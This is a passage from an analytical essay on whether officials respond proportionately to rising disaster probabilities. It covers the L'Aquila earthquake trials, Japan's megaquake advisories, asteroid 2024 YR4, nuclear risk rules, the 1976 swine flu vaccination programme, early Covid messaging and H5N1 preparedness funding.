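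A tremor of magnitude 3.9 shook the city shortly before 11 p.m. on 5 April. Vincenzo Vittorini's family debated whether to spend the night outdoors, as people in the area often do after a strong tremor. Vittorini remembered hearing that each shock made a big one less likely, and persuaded them to stay inside. A magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck at 3:32 a.m. and killed 309 people, including Vittorini's wife and nine-year-old daughter.

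The cost rule suggests that officials could have advised people in fragile buildings to sleep elsewhere, without evacuating everyone. Suppose the chance of a deadly earthquake had reached 0.1% for the next day. With 300 lives at stake, the expected loss was 0.3 deaths, or $3 million at $10 million a death. Moving 70,000 people out for a day at $100 each would have cost $7 million, more than the expected loss. But someone in a fragile building, with a one-in-ten chance of dying if the earthquake came, faced a 1-in-10,000 risk of death that day. Avoiding that risk was worth about $1,000, and a night in the car costs much less.

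Van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi used actual forecasts and damage estimates in *Are short-term evacuations warranted?* (2010) and similarly concluded that evacuating a whole city would rarely be worth the cost. They suggested concentrating on the weakest buildings on the poorest soil. The local habit of sleeping outdoors was therefore close to a proportionate response, but at least one family stayed inside because officials had reassured them.

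The prosecutors charged the experts with giving the public incomplete, imprecise and contradictory information, not with failing to predict the earthquake. In October 2012 a court convicted six scientists and De Bernardinis of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. An appeal court cleared the scientists in November 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later. Another court acquitted Bertolaso in 2016.

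While the convictions stood, Italian experts had a strong reason to warn too readily. In January 2013 the authorities passed on a warning of a possible strong earthquake in the Garfagnana area of Tuscany, and thousands of people spent a winter night out of their homes, but no large earthquake came.

Jordan and colleagues recommended that Italy set probability thresholds in advance, each linked to a response and based where possible on costs and benefits. They also recommended publishing forecasts continuously, including in quiet periods, so that people would get used to seeing the numbers change. They acknowledged that when the probability is low even at its peak, a low threshold produces mostly false alarms and a high one misses most disasters. They therefore wanted several thresholds, with cheap measures beginning at lower probabilities than expensive ones.

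### Japan's one-week advisories

Japan's alert system for the Nankai Trough, an undersea fault zone off its Pacific coast, largely fixes the response in advance. According to The Japan Times (2024), the government introduced a temporary version in 2017 and the present one in 2019, with three levels of alert. The lowest means that experts are studying unusual activity, and the other two each call for a week of extra care.

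A government panel based the two higher levels on earthquakes around the world since 1904. Of 1,437 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more, six (0.4%) were followed within a week by one of about magnitude 8 or more in the same area. Of 103 earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more, seven (7%) were followed within a week by another of similar size nearby. The usual probability for the Nankai Trough is about 0.1% a week, which matches the official long-term forecast of 70–80% within 30 years.

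Since December 2022, northern Japan has had a separate, simpler advisory for the coasts of Hokkaido and Sanriku, where a magnitude 7.3 earthquake preceded the 2011 disaster by two days. According to a Cabinet Office leaflet, about one in a hundred such earthquakes leads to a much larger one.

| Alert | Weekly probability before | Weekly probability after | Main advice for the week |
|---|---|---|---|
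| Nankai, middle level | 0.1% | About 0.4% | Check supplies, be ready to flee, carry on with daily life |
| Nankai, top level | 0.1% | About 7% | People who could not outrun a tsunami leave in advance |
| Hokkaido and Sanriku | 0.1% | About 1% | Be ready to flee, carry on with daily life |

The large gap between the two Nankai levels makes sense under the cost rule. According to The Japan Times (2025), towns have designated areas with about 520,000 residents for advance evacuation. A week away from home at $100 a day each would cost about $360 million. If one resident in 100 would otherwise die in a great earthquake, evacuation would prevent about 350 expected deaths at the top level (7%), worth $3.5 billion, and about 22 at the middle level (0.4%), worth $220 million. Evacuation would then be clearly worthwhile at the top level but not at the middle one. If one in ten would die, though,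 it would be worthwhile at both.

The first middle-level alert came on 8 August 2024, during the summer holidays, after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake off Kyushu. The probability of a megaquake had risen about fourfold, by 0.3 percentage points. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida cancelled a trip to Central Asia, and bullet trains slowed down on part of the line between Tokyo and Osaka. The seaside town of Shirahama closed its outdoor hot springs and parks for a week and cancelled its fireworks festival, according to the Associated Press article *Japan's first-ever megaquake advisory brings worry and confusion* (2024). The city of Higashi Osaka advised residents against unnecessary travel. The national advice for the middle level was to carry on as usual, and it included none of these measures.

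The rule fixed what the weather agency would announce but left towns and firms to work out what to do. A government survey reported in Jiji Press's *市町村「制度認知せず」12% 南海トラフ臨時情報* (2024) found that 12.8% of the municipalities at risk did not fully know the system or what it required of them. More than 60% said they were unsure how to respond. Some municipalities thought the national response was excessive, while others urged the government not to fear false alarms.

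The best evidence that residents were calmer comes from two online surveys, each of about 200 people per prefecture, reported in Yasumoto (2024), *南海トラフ地震臨時情報における住民の反応、フォローアップ調査*. The first ran from 9 to 11 August. The second began in mid-November, and its results are preliminary. About 80% of people had heard the alert, and most understood it. In the November survey, 75% of those in the at-risk area who had heard it said it meant an earthquake was more likely than usual, and only 19% had taken it for a prediction.

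However, few people did much to prepare. In the August survey, among people in the at-risk area who had heard the alert, 21% checked their supplies of water and food, 9% bought water, 9% checked that their furniture was secure, and 1% left home. About 20% did nothing. A separate internet survey by Ohtani and Hayashi found that 25% took no action and that the alert had little effect on preparedness, although many more people had heard of the system than a year earlier.

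The survey results on furniture are the most discouraging. Of the 3,852 people in the November survey who had heard the alert and had no furniture fixed to the wall, 2.4% fixed some of it afterwards. A bracket costs little and protects people for decades, and the region has a 70–80% chance of a great earthquake within 30 years, so brackets were already worth installing and the alert would have been a good occasion to do it. People mostly checked precautions they had already taken, which the official advice also emphasised.

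Beach trips had the opposite problem. The government had said that swimming was fine, but about three quarters of the people in the at-risk area who had planned to go to the sea that week changed or cancelled their plans, compared with 38% of those with other trips or family visits planned. Of those who had heard the alert, only 22% remembered the advice about swimming, and 48% said they had never heard that advice.

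Some of these cancellations may have been reasonable. At 0.4% a week, the chance of a great earthquake during a four-hour visit to the beach is about 1 in 10,000. If a swimmer caught by the tsunami had a one-in-ten chance of dying, the expected loss would be about $100, compared with $24 in an ordinary week. Skipping the visit made sense for someone who would have paid $50 for it but not for someone who had looked forward to it all year, and a town that closes its beach keeps both of them away.

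Experts disagree about whether the advice itself caused the inaction. Naoya Sekiya of the University of Tokyo suggested in Jiji Press' *8割認知も2割「行動せず」 南海トラフ臨時情報* (2024) that people had paid more attention to the permission to carry on as normal than to the call for caution. But in November, only 47% of those in the at-risk area who had heard the alert clearly remembered being told they could carry on as normal, compared with 66% who remembered the advice to check their preparations. People may have forgotten some of the advice by then, but by these figures the call for caution was better known.

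The northern system had its first test after an earthquake off Aomori at 11:15 p.m. on 8 December 2025. The weather agency issued the advisory at 2 a.m. the next morning, and Jiji Press' *Many in Japan Urged to Stay Ready to Evacuate after Aomori Quake* (2025) reported that it covered 182 municipalities. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi spoke to the public that morning (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *Press Conference by Prime Minister TAKAICHI Sanae on the Earthquake*, 2025). The weekly probability had risen from 0.1% to 1%, and officials did not have to meet to decide whether to announce it.

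No great earthquake followed. Adnkronos' *Japanese Public Urged to Stay Vigilant after Quake Advisory Ends* (2025) reports that when the advisory ended a week later, an official promised to ask local governments and businesses what they had done and what problems they had met. *Earthquake Advisory* (2026) reports that a second advisory for the same 182 municipalities came only four months later, after a magnitude 7.7 earthquake on 20 April 2026.

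### An asteroid crosses 1%

Asteroid 2024 YR4 tested a threshold that many governments share. A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid on 27 December 2024, and three centres in the United States and Europe soon calculated a roughly 0.05% chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032. The asteroid is about 60 metres across and could devastate a city in a direct hit. It is three times as wide as the object that exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia in 2013 and injured more than 1,500 people.

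Two groups endorsed by the United Nations had agreed in advance how to respond to an asteroid like 2024 YR4. The International Asteroid Warning Network, which links observatories and space agencies, warns governments about any asteroid wider than 10 metres with more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, in which space agencies discuss how to deflect asteroids, is supposed to begin planning when the chance exceeds 1%, the asteroid is wider than 50 metres and the impact would come within 50 years. 2024 YR4 met both groups' criteria on 27 January 2025.

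Borzych's *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025) reviewed the response for NASA, using 36 interviews and about 900 emails. NASA alerted other American agencies on 28 January, eight days after a new president took office, when some of its government contacts were out of date. The warning network notified the UN the next day, for the first time outside an exercise, and the UN passed the warning to its member states on 30 January.

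The estimate kept climbing and peaked at 3.1% on 18 February. Two days later it was below 1%, and on 24 February NASA put it at 0.004%. The European Space Agency's figure soon fell to 0.001%.

For asteroids that miss, the estimated chance of impact often rises before falling to zero because of how astronomers calculate it. Suppose observations show that on the day of the possible impact the asteroid will be somewhere on a strip a million kilometres long, with every position equally likely. Earth is about 13,000 kilometres wide, so if it lies on the strip, the chance of impact is 1.3%. Better observations then rule out half of the strip. If Earth is in the remaining half, the chance doubles to 2.6%, and if not, it falls to zero.

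If 1,000 asteroids each have a 1.3% chance of impact, about 500 would have a 2.6% chance after the new observations. Only 13 would hit Earth, so 487 of the 500 rising estimates would belong to asteroids that miss. Actual estimates fall more gradually, because positions near the edge of the strip are less likely than those in the middle. A rise in the estimate means the asteroid has become more dangerous as far as anyone knows, but a miss is still by far the most likely outcome.

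Astronomers could therefore tell officials how the estimate was likely to change. In mid-January Davide Farnocchia, who calculates orbits for NASA, gave a 70% chance that it would rise above 1%. A calibrated estimate equals the average of its possible future values, so this forecast implies that the probability should already have been at least 0.7% (70% of 1%). NASA's figure on 21 January was 0.55%, but the other two centres had 0.99% and 0.89% around then, so NASA's may have been a little low.

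On 4 February, Farnocchia (2025) told the warning network in the presentation *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* that the impact probability would probably drop below 0.1% but might exceed 20% in the worst case. Farnocchia also estimated that astronomers should expect a 1% warning like this one about once in 50 years, since an asteroid of this size hits Earth about once in 5,000 years and one in 100 such warnings should come true.

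The threshold also influenced how the centres worked. They compared their data and methods in late January and agreed that small differences were acceptable, but that all three should cross 1% at the same time. This prevented one agency from raising an alarm while another stayed silent. But it could lead a centre to delay announcing a rise until the others agreed, though here the delay was at most a few days.

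The mission planners did not strictly follow their own rule. On 5 February they decided it was too early to recommend space missions and planned to look again in late April or early May, when the asteroid would fade from view. Borzych notes that the thresholds are recommendations, and that NASA expected to lose little time by waiting. The choice looks proportionate, because a few more weeks of observation had almost no downside and would probably rule out an impact.

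Waiting still carried a small risk. If the estimate had been above 1% when the asteroid faded, astronomers could not have refined it until 2028, four years before the possible impact. Analysts later found that a reconnaissance mission would in theory have had to launch in December 2025 to reach the asteroid well before then. Brent Barbee, the NASA engineer who led the analysis, said nobody could currently prepare a mission that fast.

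The review's main criticism concerns the period before the estimate reached 1%. Radar could have measured the orbit very precisely, but the only suitable radar could not see the asteroid after about 29 December, just as the asteroid reached the first level of the hazard scale. An infrared telescope in Hawaii could have observed it until 2 January, but the astronomers there had not heard about it. Asking them to look would have taken very little effort, so the threshold for asking could be far below 1%. The warning network has since tried an automatic alert for an asteroid that briefly reached the first level in April 2025.

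NASA's public messages were cautious. It declined to publish a map of the strip of land where the asteroid might fall, and asked some outside organisations not to publish one either. The European Space Agency advised its partners to point out that a 1% chance of impact meant a 99% chance of a miss. When an amateur scientist published a fairly accurate map, a newspaper redrew it with the strip wrongly crossing several more countries, and some smaller papers copied the error. Borzych judges most of the coverage accurate and the communication generally a success. This is not an independent judgement, since Borzych was on a fellowship in the NASA office that had coordinated the response, and nobody seems to have measured how much the public worried.

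A fixed rule also covers only the cases its writers anticipated. By June 2025 the estimated chance that 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon had risen to 4.3%, higher than the estimate for Earth had ever been. An impact there could threaten satellites, but neither NASA's planetary defence office nor the warning network had instructions to monitor impacts on the Moon.

### How nuclear regulators judge an increase

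Operators of American nuclear power plants often ask permission to change a procedure or test a part less frequently, which may slightly raise the risk of an accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission judges these requests partly with Regulatory Guide 1.174, first issued in 1998. The guide limits both the total yearly probability of reactor core damage and the amount a change can add to it.

| Increase in yearly probability of core damage | Total for the reactor | Usual decision |
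|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Not needed, unless it may be well above 1 in 10,000 | Will consider the change |
| Between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000 | Below 1 in 10,000 | Will consider the change |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Any | Will not normally consider the change |

The limits are ten times stricter for accidents that would release a large amount of radiation before people nearby could leave. To get approval, the operator must also keep adequate safety margins and several independent layers of protection, and monitor the effects of the change.

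The guide sets no limit on the relative increase in risk. A change that raised a reactor's risk from 1 to 9 in 10 million would multiply it by nine, but the increase would still count as very small. A change that raised the risk from 50 to 65 in a million would multiply it by only 1.3, but the increase of 15 in a million would be too large to consider.

The baseline doesn't matter under the cost rule, but the guide is stricter with reactors that are already risky, for good reasons. The same neighbours bear all of a reactor's risk, so a limit on the total protects them from a long series of small increases. A high total also suggests that the operator should look for ways to lower the risk and that the calculation may have missed other problems.

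The limits also apply to each reactor separately. If each of the roughly 95 American reactors had a 1-in-10,000 chance of core damage a year, the chance of at least one such accident in the country would be just under 1% a year, or about 9% over a decade.

Unlike earthquake officials, nuclear regulators can prevent an increase in risk by refusing the change an operator proposes. The guide therefore works as a model for risks that people choose to increase, but much less well for risks that rise by themselves.

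### Do false alarms cost trust?

At a threshold of 1%, about 99 of every 100 alerts will be false alarms, so even a well-designed rule could fail if people stop listening. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from tornado warnings. About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. *Sources of Bias in Naturalistic Decision Making Under Risk* (Qin, 2024) reports that the National Weather Service issues them when the probability is 10% or higher.

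Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 across areas that differed in the share of warnings that were false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12–29% and injuries by 14–32%. This evidence is worrying because it is based on actual casualties rather than what people said they would do. But areas with many false alarms may differ in ways that the analysis did not capture.

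Survey evidence is mixed on whether false alarms make people less likely to take shelter. Ripberger and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found that people who thought the warnings inaccurate trusted the Weather Service less and were less likely to say they would take shelter. Their opinions partly reflected the actual record of warnings where they lived. But Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States and found that a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether people took protective action. Most people also thought the warnings more accurate than they were. If residents don't notice false alarms, they are unlikely to be put off by them, and the extra deaths that Simmons and Sutter found may have another explanation.

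In an experiment, researchers can vary the false alarms and keep everything else the same. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided over a series of simulated nights whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but failing to salt on a freezing night brought a large penalty. Participants saw a temperature forecast and advice from a computer, and the share of false alarms varied between groups.

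Very high and very low shares of false alarms both led to worse decisions. A system that rarely gives a false alarm presumably also misses many freezing nights. Slightly reducing the share of false alarms did not significantly change whether people followed the advice. But when the forecast included the probability of freezing, people followed the advice more often and made better decisions. A percentage seems to make a false alarm less damaging, perhaps because someone who reads "30%" and wakes to a mild morning has no reason to think the forecaster was wrong.

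People who know the probability of a disaster can still protect themselves too rarely. Qin reviews experiments in which participants saw the chance of a tornado and could pay for protection. In one, protection cost 90 points and an unprotected hit cost 1,000, so protection was worthwhile whenever the chance exceeded 9%. Participants slightly overestimated the chance but still protected themselves too rarely. Qin's own three experiments suggest that people set their threshold for acting too high, somewhere between the correct level and 50%. An official would correct this mistake more directly by announcing the level at which people should act as well as the probability.

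All of these studies concern dangers more frequent than a great earthquake, and the participants could learn from repeated experience. There is a little evidence from Japan on how people react after one alert with no disaster. In Yasumoto's November survey, 41% of people in the at-risk area who had heard that the August alert was over said they had felt relieved. Another 29% had worried about whether it was safe to relax, and only 4% had concluded that they no longer needed to prepare. About half of the whole sample said they would change or cancel a trip if another alert came, a higher share than had done so in August. People usually do less than they say they will, but these answers show no sign of lost trust.

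However, one false alarm is a weak test. When Japan set up its northern advisory, officials expected to issue it about once every two years. At that rate, a resident who lived to 80 would experience about 40 week-long advisories, with a one-in-three chance that a great earthquake would follow at least one of them. Sleeping with shoes and a packed bag by the bed for 40 weeks is a small burden in return for being ready. Closing the beaches and hotels for 40 weeks would cost far more, and a town that did so for the first few advisories would probably stop long before the earthquake came.

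## What did governments do when a pandemic became more likely?

Pandemic planners have much less evidence than astronomers, who can calculate an asteroid's chance of hitting Earth from its orbit, or earthquake forecasters, who can count what followed similar tremors. New viruses differ from one another, and the modern record includes only a handful of pandemics, so planners have to rely on expert judgement. In the spring of 1976, the American government's flu experts mostly kept their estimates to themselves.

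### Swine flu at Fort Dix

In January 1976 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with flu. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, identified swine flu in the dead man and three others. Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), in *The Swine Flu Affair*, reconstructed what followed at the request of the next health secretary, mostly from interviews with participants.

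The virus resembled the one blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans, and hardly anyone under 50 would have had antibodies to it. Investigators eventually confirmed 13 cases, and blood tests suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught the virus. But the investigators found no sign that it had spread among people in the surrounding towns, at other army camps or abroad.

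CDC's vaccine advisers met on 10 March. Most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but nobody said a number aloud. There had been three flu pandemics in the previous 58 years, or about 5% a year, so an adviser who thought 2% believed this virus added less to the coming year's risk than the usual background risk. Over the next two weeks, descriptions of the risk became stronger, although no new evidence had arrived.

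| Date | Who | How they described the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Vaccine advisers | A pandemic was possible |
| 13 March | David Sencer, director of CDC | A "strong possibility" |
| 15 March | Officials briefing David Mathews, the health secretary | Probability "unknown" |
| 15 March | Mathews, writing to the budget director | The virus "will kill one million Americans" |
| 24 March | President Gerald Ford | A "very real possibility" of an epidemic |

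Mathews had merged two questions, whether the virus would spread and whether it would be as deadly as in 1918. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that a 2% chance of spread and a 2% chance of that severity would give a combined chance of 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500.

Mathews asked for the probability and was told it was "unknown". That convinced him to act, because he reasoned that an unknown probability had to be more than zero, which was enough to justify action if there was time. He also thought no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that "the probability was so low we decided not to try". Theodore Cooper, the senior health official under Mathews, also refused to give Ford a number, though he once offered "one to 99".

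Manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilised eggs and needed an order within about two weeks. Sencer tied the decision to vaccinate everybody to the same deadline, although injections could not begin until summer. On 24 March Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate every American.

### Forty million injections

Trials in the spring showed that one dose of the vaccine did not work well in children, who were expected to spread the disease most. Insurers then refused to cover the manufacturers. A bill making the government the defendant in any lawsuit over the vaccine seemed unlikely to pass before the summer recess until a mysterious illness killed people who had attended a veterans' convention in Philadelphia. CDC ruled out flu within days and a House committee then stalled, but the Senate took up the bill and Ford signed it on 12 August.

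Injections began on 1 October. Ten days later, three elderly people with heart disease died shortly after vaccination at the same Pittsburgh clinic, and nine states suspended their programmes. Health officials had expected coincidental deaths like these but had not prepared the press for them. By 16 December more than 40 million people, a little over a quarter of adults, had received the vaccine.

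In late November a Minnesota doctor reported a vaccinated patient with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is occasionally fatal. More reports followed, and the government suspended the programme on 16 December. Vaccinated people turned out to be about eleven times as likely to develop the syndrome as unvaccinated people, but their risk was only about 1 in 105,000, and their risk of dying from it was 1 in 2 million. That is roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths among 40 million people. *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a later review, gives a similar figure, one extra case per 100,000 people.

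The elevenfold ratio would have mattered little during a pandemic. But there was almost no swine flu anywhere, so even a 1-in-105,000 risk was hard to justify, and stopping was close to proportionate.

### The question that went unanswered

At the March meeting, Russell Alexander, a public health professor, asked what evidence about the disease would make the government stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead. A reporter who was there said nobody answered. Stating a probability and fixing a point for reconsidering would have been most likely to change the outcome at this step.

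The decision to buy swine flu vaccine in 1976 would probably have been the same whether the probability of an epidemic was 2% or 20%. Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) estimated that an epidemic could cost more than $6 billion. The expected loss was therefore $120 million at 2%, slightly less than the vaccination budget, and $1.2 billion at 20%. Valuing each death at $10 million would raise the expected loss enough to justify the purchase even at 2%.

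Injecting everyone before a second outbreak was a closer call. Suppose the programme had reached 150 million people, the most that CDC specialists thought realistic. At one death per 2 million, the side effect would have killed about 75. Suppose also that a pandemic would have killed 100,000 Americans, about as many as the one in 1968, and that early vaccination would have saved half of them. If waiting for a second outbreak would have lost a third of that benefit, it would have cost about 17,000 lives in a pandemic. Vaccinating early would then have saved lives on balance if the probability of a pandemic was above 0.44%.

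In March nearly every adviser's private estimate of the chance of a pandemic was above that level. But the virus did not appear anywhere for months, even during the southern hemisphere's winter. If a virus about to cause a pandemic had a 90% chance of appearing by 1 October, an adviser who began at 2% should have lowered the estimate to 0.2% by then, and one who began at 20% should have lowered it to 2.4%. The first adviser should then have favoured storing the vaccine, while the second should have carried on. Neither had given a number, so they could not discover that they disagreed.

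This calculation uses a side-effect rate that nobody knew in October, and the one-third loss from waiting is a guess. Sencer's staff thought waiting would lose far more, because the virus could cross the country in under two months while vaccination would take two or three. Some state officials who doubted the threat said they could have vaccinated everyone in six weeks to two months.

A probability estimate alone might not have changed the decision, since Mathews's remark about voters suggests that he would have felt bound to act at 2% or 5% as well. Neustadt and Fineberg think the more practical remedy was to keep the vaccine in storage and set an automatic trigger for using it, such as a second outbreak of a given size. This action threshold would have protected officials from the charge that they had done nothing.

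Thirty years later, Sencer and Millar (2006) defended the programme in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*. They argue that overreaction is better than underreaction when lives are at stake, and that the money wasted was trivial beside the cost of a pandemic. They concede that the decision to start vaccinating people deserves serious debate. They also write that CDC had deliberately played down the 1918 pandemic. That is hard to reconcile with Sencer's memorandum, which lists the 1918 death toll as its second fact.

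Other governments saw the same evidence and did less. Britain planned to vaccinate high-risk groups and kept a small stockpile, and Canada's advisers recommended vaccine for about half the population. The World Health Organization (WHO) advised countries to wait and see. *WHO Knows Best?* (Dehner 2010) attributes that advice largely to the limited capacity of WHO's member states, so the advice is poor evidence that WHO judged the probability better.

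### "Low" in January 2020

Officials made nearly the opposite mistake at the start of Covid-19. In January and February 2020, the CDC repeatedly described the immediate risk to the American public as low. This was true, since the country had confirmed only a handful of cases, but it gave little indication of the risk in the following month.

If 100 people in the United States were infected on 1 February, the chance that a given American was one of them was about 1 in 3 million. If infections doubled every three days, there would be 1.6 million by 14 March. The probability of a pandemic was already large on 1 February, even though the risk to any one person that day was tiny.

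By February, the CDC was distinguishing on its website between the immediate risk to most Americans, which it called low, and the potential threat to public health, which it called high. Britain's chief medical officers raised the national risk level from low to moderate on 30 January. They explained that the risk to individuals had not changed but that the government should plan for a wider outbreak. The label alone did not show that its meaning had changed.

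Officials told the public that the risk was low without giving these explanations. On 1 February the US surgeon general, Jerome Adams, posted a rhyme on Twitter saying that the risk was low for coronavirus but high for flu. This was accurate about infections that week but badly wrong as advice on what to worry about. On 25 February a senior CDC official, Nancy Messonnier, warned that the only question was when the virus would spread within the country. The next day President Trump told reporters that the risk to Americans remained very low.

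In a Gallup poll taken in the first half of February, only 36% of Americans were worried that they or a relative would be exposed to the virus. The question was about the future, so most people seem to have expected the low risk to last. But the poll doesn't show how much of this was due to official wording and how much to the outbreak being distant, with few local cases. Nobody seems to have tested the two wordings against each other at the time.

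Governments also differed in how soon they acted.

| | Taiwan | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| First checks on arrivals from Wuhan | 31 December | 22 January | 17 January |
| First confirmed case | 21 January | 31 January | 21 January |
| Ban on most visitors from China | 6 February | None | 2 February |
| National advice to limit gatherings or contact | Late March | 16 March | 16 March |
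| Covid deaths per million by the end of 2020 | 0.3 | About 1,100 | About 1,050 |

Taiwan began checking passengers on the day China reported an unexplained pneumonia to the world, when the probability of a pandemic was still small. Checking a few flights costs very little, so the cost rule supports it even at odds of 1 in 1,000. Taiwan then traced contacts and rationed masks, and had so few cases that it could impose broader restrictions later than Britain did.

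Early border controls do not explain the whole difference, because the United States restricted travel from China four days before Taiwan's ban. The United States had few working tests in February, partly because the CDC's first kits were faulty, and could not detect the virus spreading. Taiwan is also an island, and both Taiwan and South Korea had prepared for outbreaks like those they had already experienced. Taiwan had an outbreak of SARS, a related virus, in 2003, and another coronavirus killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015. South Korea approved its first commercial Covid test on 4 February.

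### Bird flu since 2024

H5N1, a strain of bird flu that has killed about half of the people with confirmed infections since 2003, turned up in American dairy cattle in March 2024. A Texas dairy worker tested positive soon afterwards. Officials have since described the risk to the general public as low, much as they did with COVID-19 in early 2020.

CDC also has a tool for judging pandemic potential. Experts rate a virus from 1 to 10 on properties such as how well it binds to human cells. Weighted averages of these ratings give one score for the virus's potential to spread between people and another for the harm it would do if it spread. The Texas virus scored 5.79 and 6.12, both "moderate". A 2017 strain of another bird flu, H7N9, scored higher on both and caused no pandemic. The scores rank viruses for vaccine planning and aren't probabilities. A minister who learns that a score has gone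 from 5 to 6 therefore can't work out the absolute increase in the probability of a pandemic, and can't apply the cost rule.

Forecasters do give probabilities. In January 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the evidence and the prediction markets and put the chance of an H5N1 pandemic within a year at about 5%. No pandemic came in 2025, which would happen 19 times out of 20 if the chance was 5%.

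The risk from the existing outbreak was much smaller than the risk from a possible pandemic. The United States confirmed about 70 human cases in the first year after the cattle outbreak began, or about one per 5 million people. If a pandemic had a 5% chance of happening and would infect a quarter of the population, an average American's chance of being infected in one was 1.25%, more than 60,000 times as high. Undetected cases would narrow the gap, but not by much. For someone who doesn't work with animals, almost all of the danger came from a possible pandemic, which the word "low" didn't cover.

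The virus was still infecting people in late 2026. Avian Flu Diary's *ECDC Update & Risk Assessment* (2026) quotes the European disease agency as counting five American cases in October and November, three in Washington State and two in Oregon. Four were dairy workers, and officials had given no details of how the fifth person caught the virus. One of the five, who had other health problems, died on 1 November. WHO's *Influenza A(H5N1)* (2026) calls this the first reported death linked to infected dairy cattle.

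WHO found no evidence of spread between people and rated the risk as low for the public and low to moderate for those who work with infected animals. None of the five patients' close contacts fell ill. Another patient, a trader whom Chinese border staff screened on arrival from Vietnam, had no known contact with animals, but later samples from the trader and tests of two relatives were negative.

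Evidence about the probability of a pandemic is more mixed. *Avian influenza overview September–November 2026* (2026) counts 419 detections in birds across 27 countries in Europe, with numbers rising after a late start. Gray (2026), in *Bird flu outbreak raises pandemic concerns as virus spreads across US farms*, reports experts' warnings that bird flu and seasonal flu circulating together could produce a virus that spreads between people. The two viruses could swap genes in a person infected with both. That possibility raises the risk of a pandemic but does not change the current risk to the general public.

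The United States increased its funding for a pandemic flu vaccine, then cancelled it. In July 2024 the government awarded the vaccine maker Moderna $176 million to develop an mRNA vaccine against pandemic flu, and in January 2025 it added $590 million. In May 2025 the new administration cancelled the award. The health department said that further investment was not scientifically or ethically justifiable and that mRNA technology remained under-tested. On the same day Moderna announced that 98% of the roughly 300 adults in a trial had reached antibody levels thought to be protective. In August the department ended 22 other mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

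The official assessment of the virus barely changed between January and May, so a fall in the estimated probability can't explain the reversal, and the department didn't claim it could. The department objected to the technology. Under the cost rule, that objection is a claim about how much the vaccine would reduce the loss.

That claim would have to be very strong. If an H5N1 pandemic had a 5% chance and would do $1 trillion of damage, the expected loss was $50 billion, and the full $766 million was worth spending if the vaccine cut that loss by about 1.5%. At a probability of 1%, the vaccine would have had to cut the loss by about 7.7%. The government already had a few million doses of older H5 vaccines, which lowers the value of a new one. But manufacturers grow most flu vaccine in eggs, as they did in 1976, and bird flu kills the hens that lay them. An mRNA vaccine doesn't need eggs, and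 factories can make it sooner after a new strain appears.

The US government responded faster to egg prices. In February 2025, with eggs at record prices, the agriculture department announced a $1 billion plan against bird flu. It set aside $500 million to protect farms from infection, $400 million for farmers who had lost birds, and $100 million for research, including vaccines for poultry. Some of this money probably also lowered the pandemic risk, since keeping the virus off farms reduces people's exposure, but that was not its main purpose.

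### Did the money follow the probability?

The experience of outbreaks explains American emergency spending better than changes in probability do, with one large exception.

| Threat | Situation when Congress acted | Emergency money |
|---|---|---|
| H5N1 bird flu, 2005–06 | Deaths in Asia, no American cases | About $6.1 billion |
| Swine flu, 2009 | Pandemic spreading in the United States | About $7.7 billion |
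| Ebola, 2014 | Epidemic in West Africa, four cases diagnosed in the United States | About $5.4 billion |
| Zika, 2016 | Local spread in Florida | About $1.1 billion |

The exception is 2005, when Congress paid for vaccine factories and drug stockpiles before any American had caught the virus. Past disasters probably helped prompt that decision. Hurricane Katrina had just shown the consequences of being unprepared, and President George W. Bush had spent part of that summer reading a history of the 1918 pandemic. The government also acted before a disaster in 1976, after Mathews sent a new book about the 1918 pandemic to colleagues and to Ford.

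Funding between outbreaks is a better test, because the risk of a pandemic persists. The main U.S. federal grants that help states prepare for health emergencies fell from about $940 million in 2002, just after the anthrax attacks, to about $675 million in 2019. Grants for hospital preparedness fell from about $515 million in 2003 to about $265 million. Nothing suggests that pandemics had become less likely, and the new viruses that emerged in those years suggested the opposite.

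Covid barely changed permanent funding for pandemic preparedness. By 2024 the state grants had risen to about $735 million, up 9% in five years, while prices rose by more than 20%. In 2022 President Biden asked Congress for $88 billion over five years to prepare for future pandemics, but Congress did not provide it. Outbreaks bring in money for the immediate response, and little of it becomes permanent.

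The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid would cost the United States about $16 trillion, counting lives and lost output. Marco Marani and colleagues estimated in 2021, from four centuries of epidemics, that a pandemic as severe as Covid has about a 2% chance of occurring in any year. Together these estimates give an expected loss of $320 billion a year. Biden's plan, at $17.6 billion a year, would have paid for itself if it had reduced that loss by 5.5%.

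It is uncertain whether better preparation would have reduced Covid deaths. In 2019 an international index ranked the United States first for pandemic preparedness, but the country later had one of the highest Covid death rates among rich countries. Officials had no working test in February 2020, and the country's laboratories and stockpiles could not make up for that.

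## Did governments respond to terrorism in proportion to its probability?

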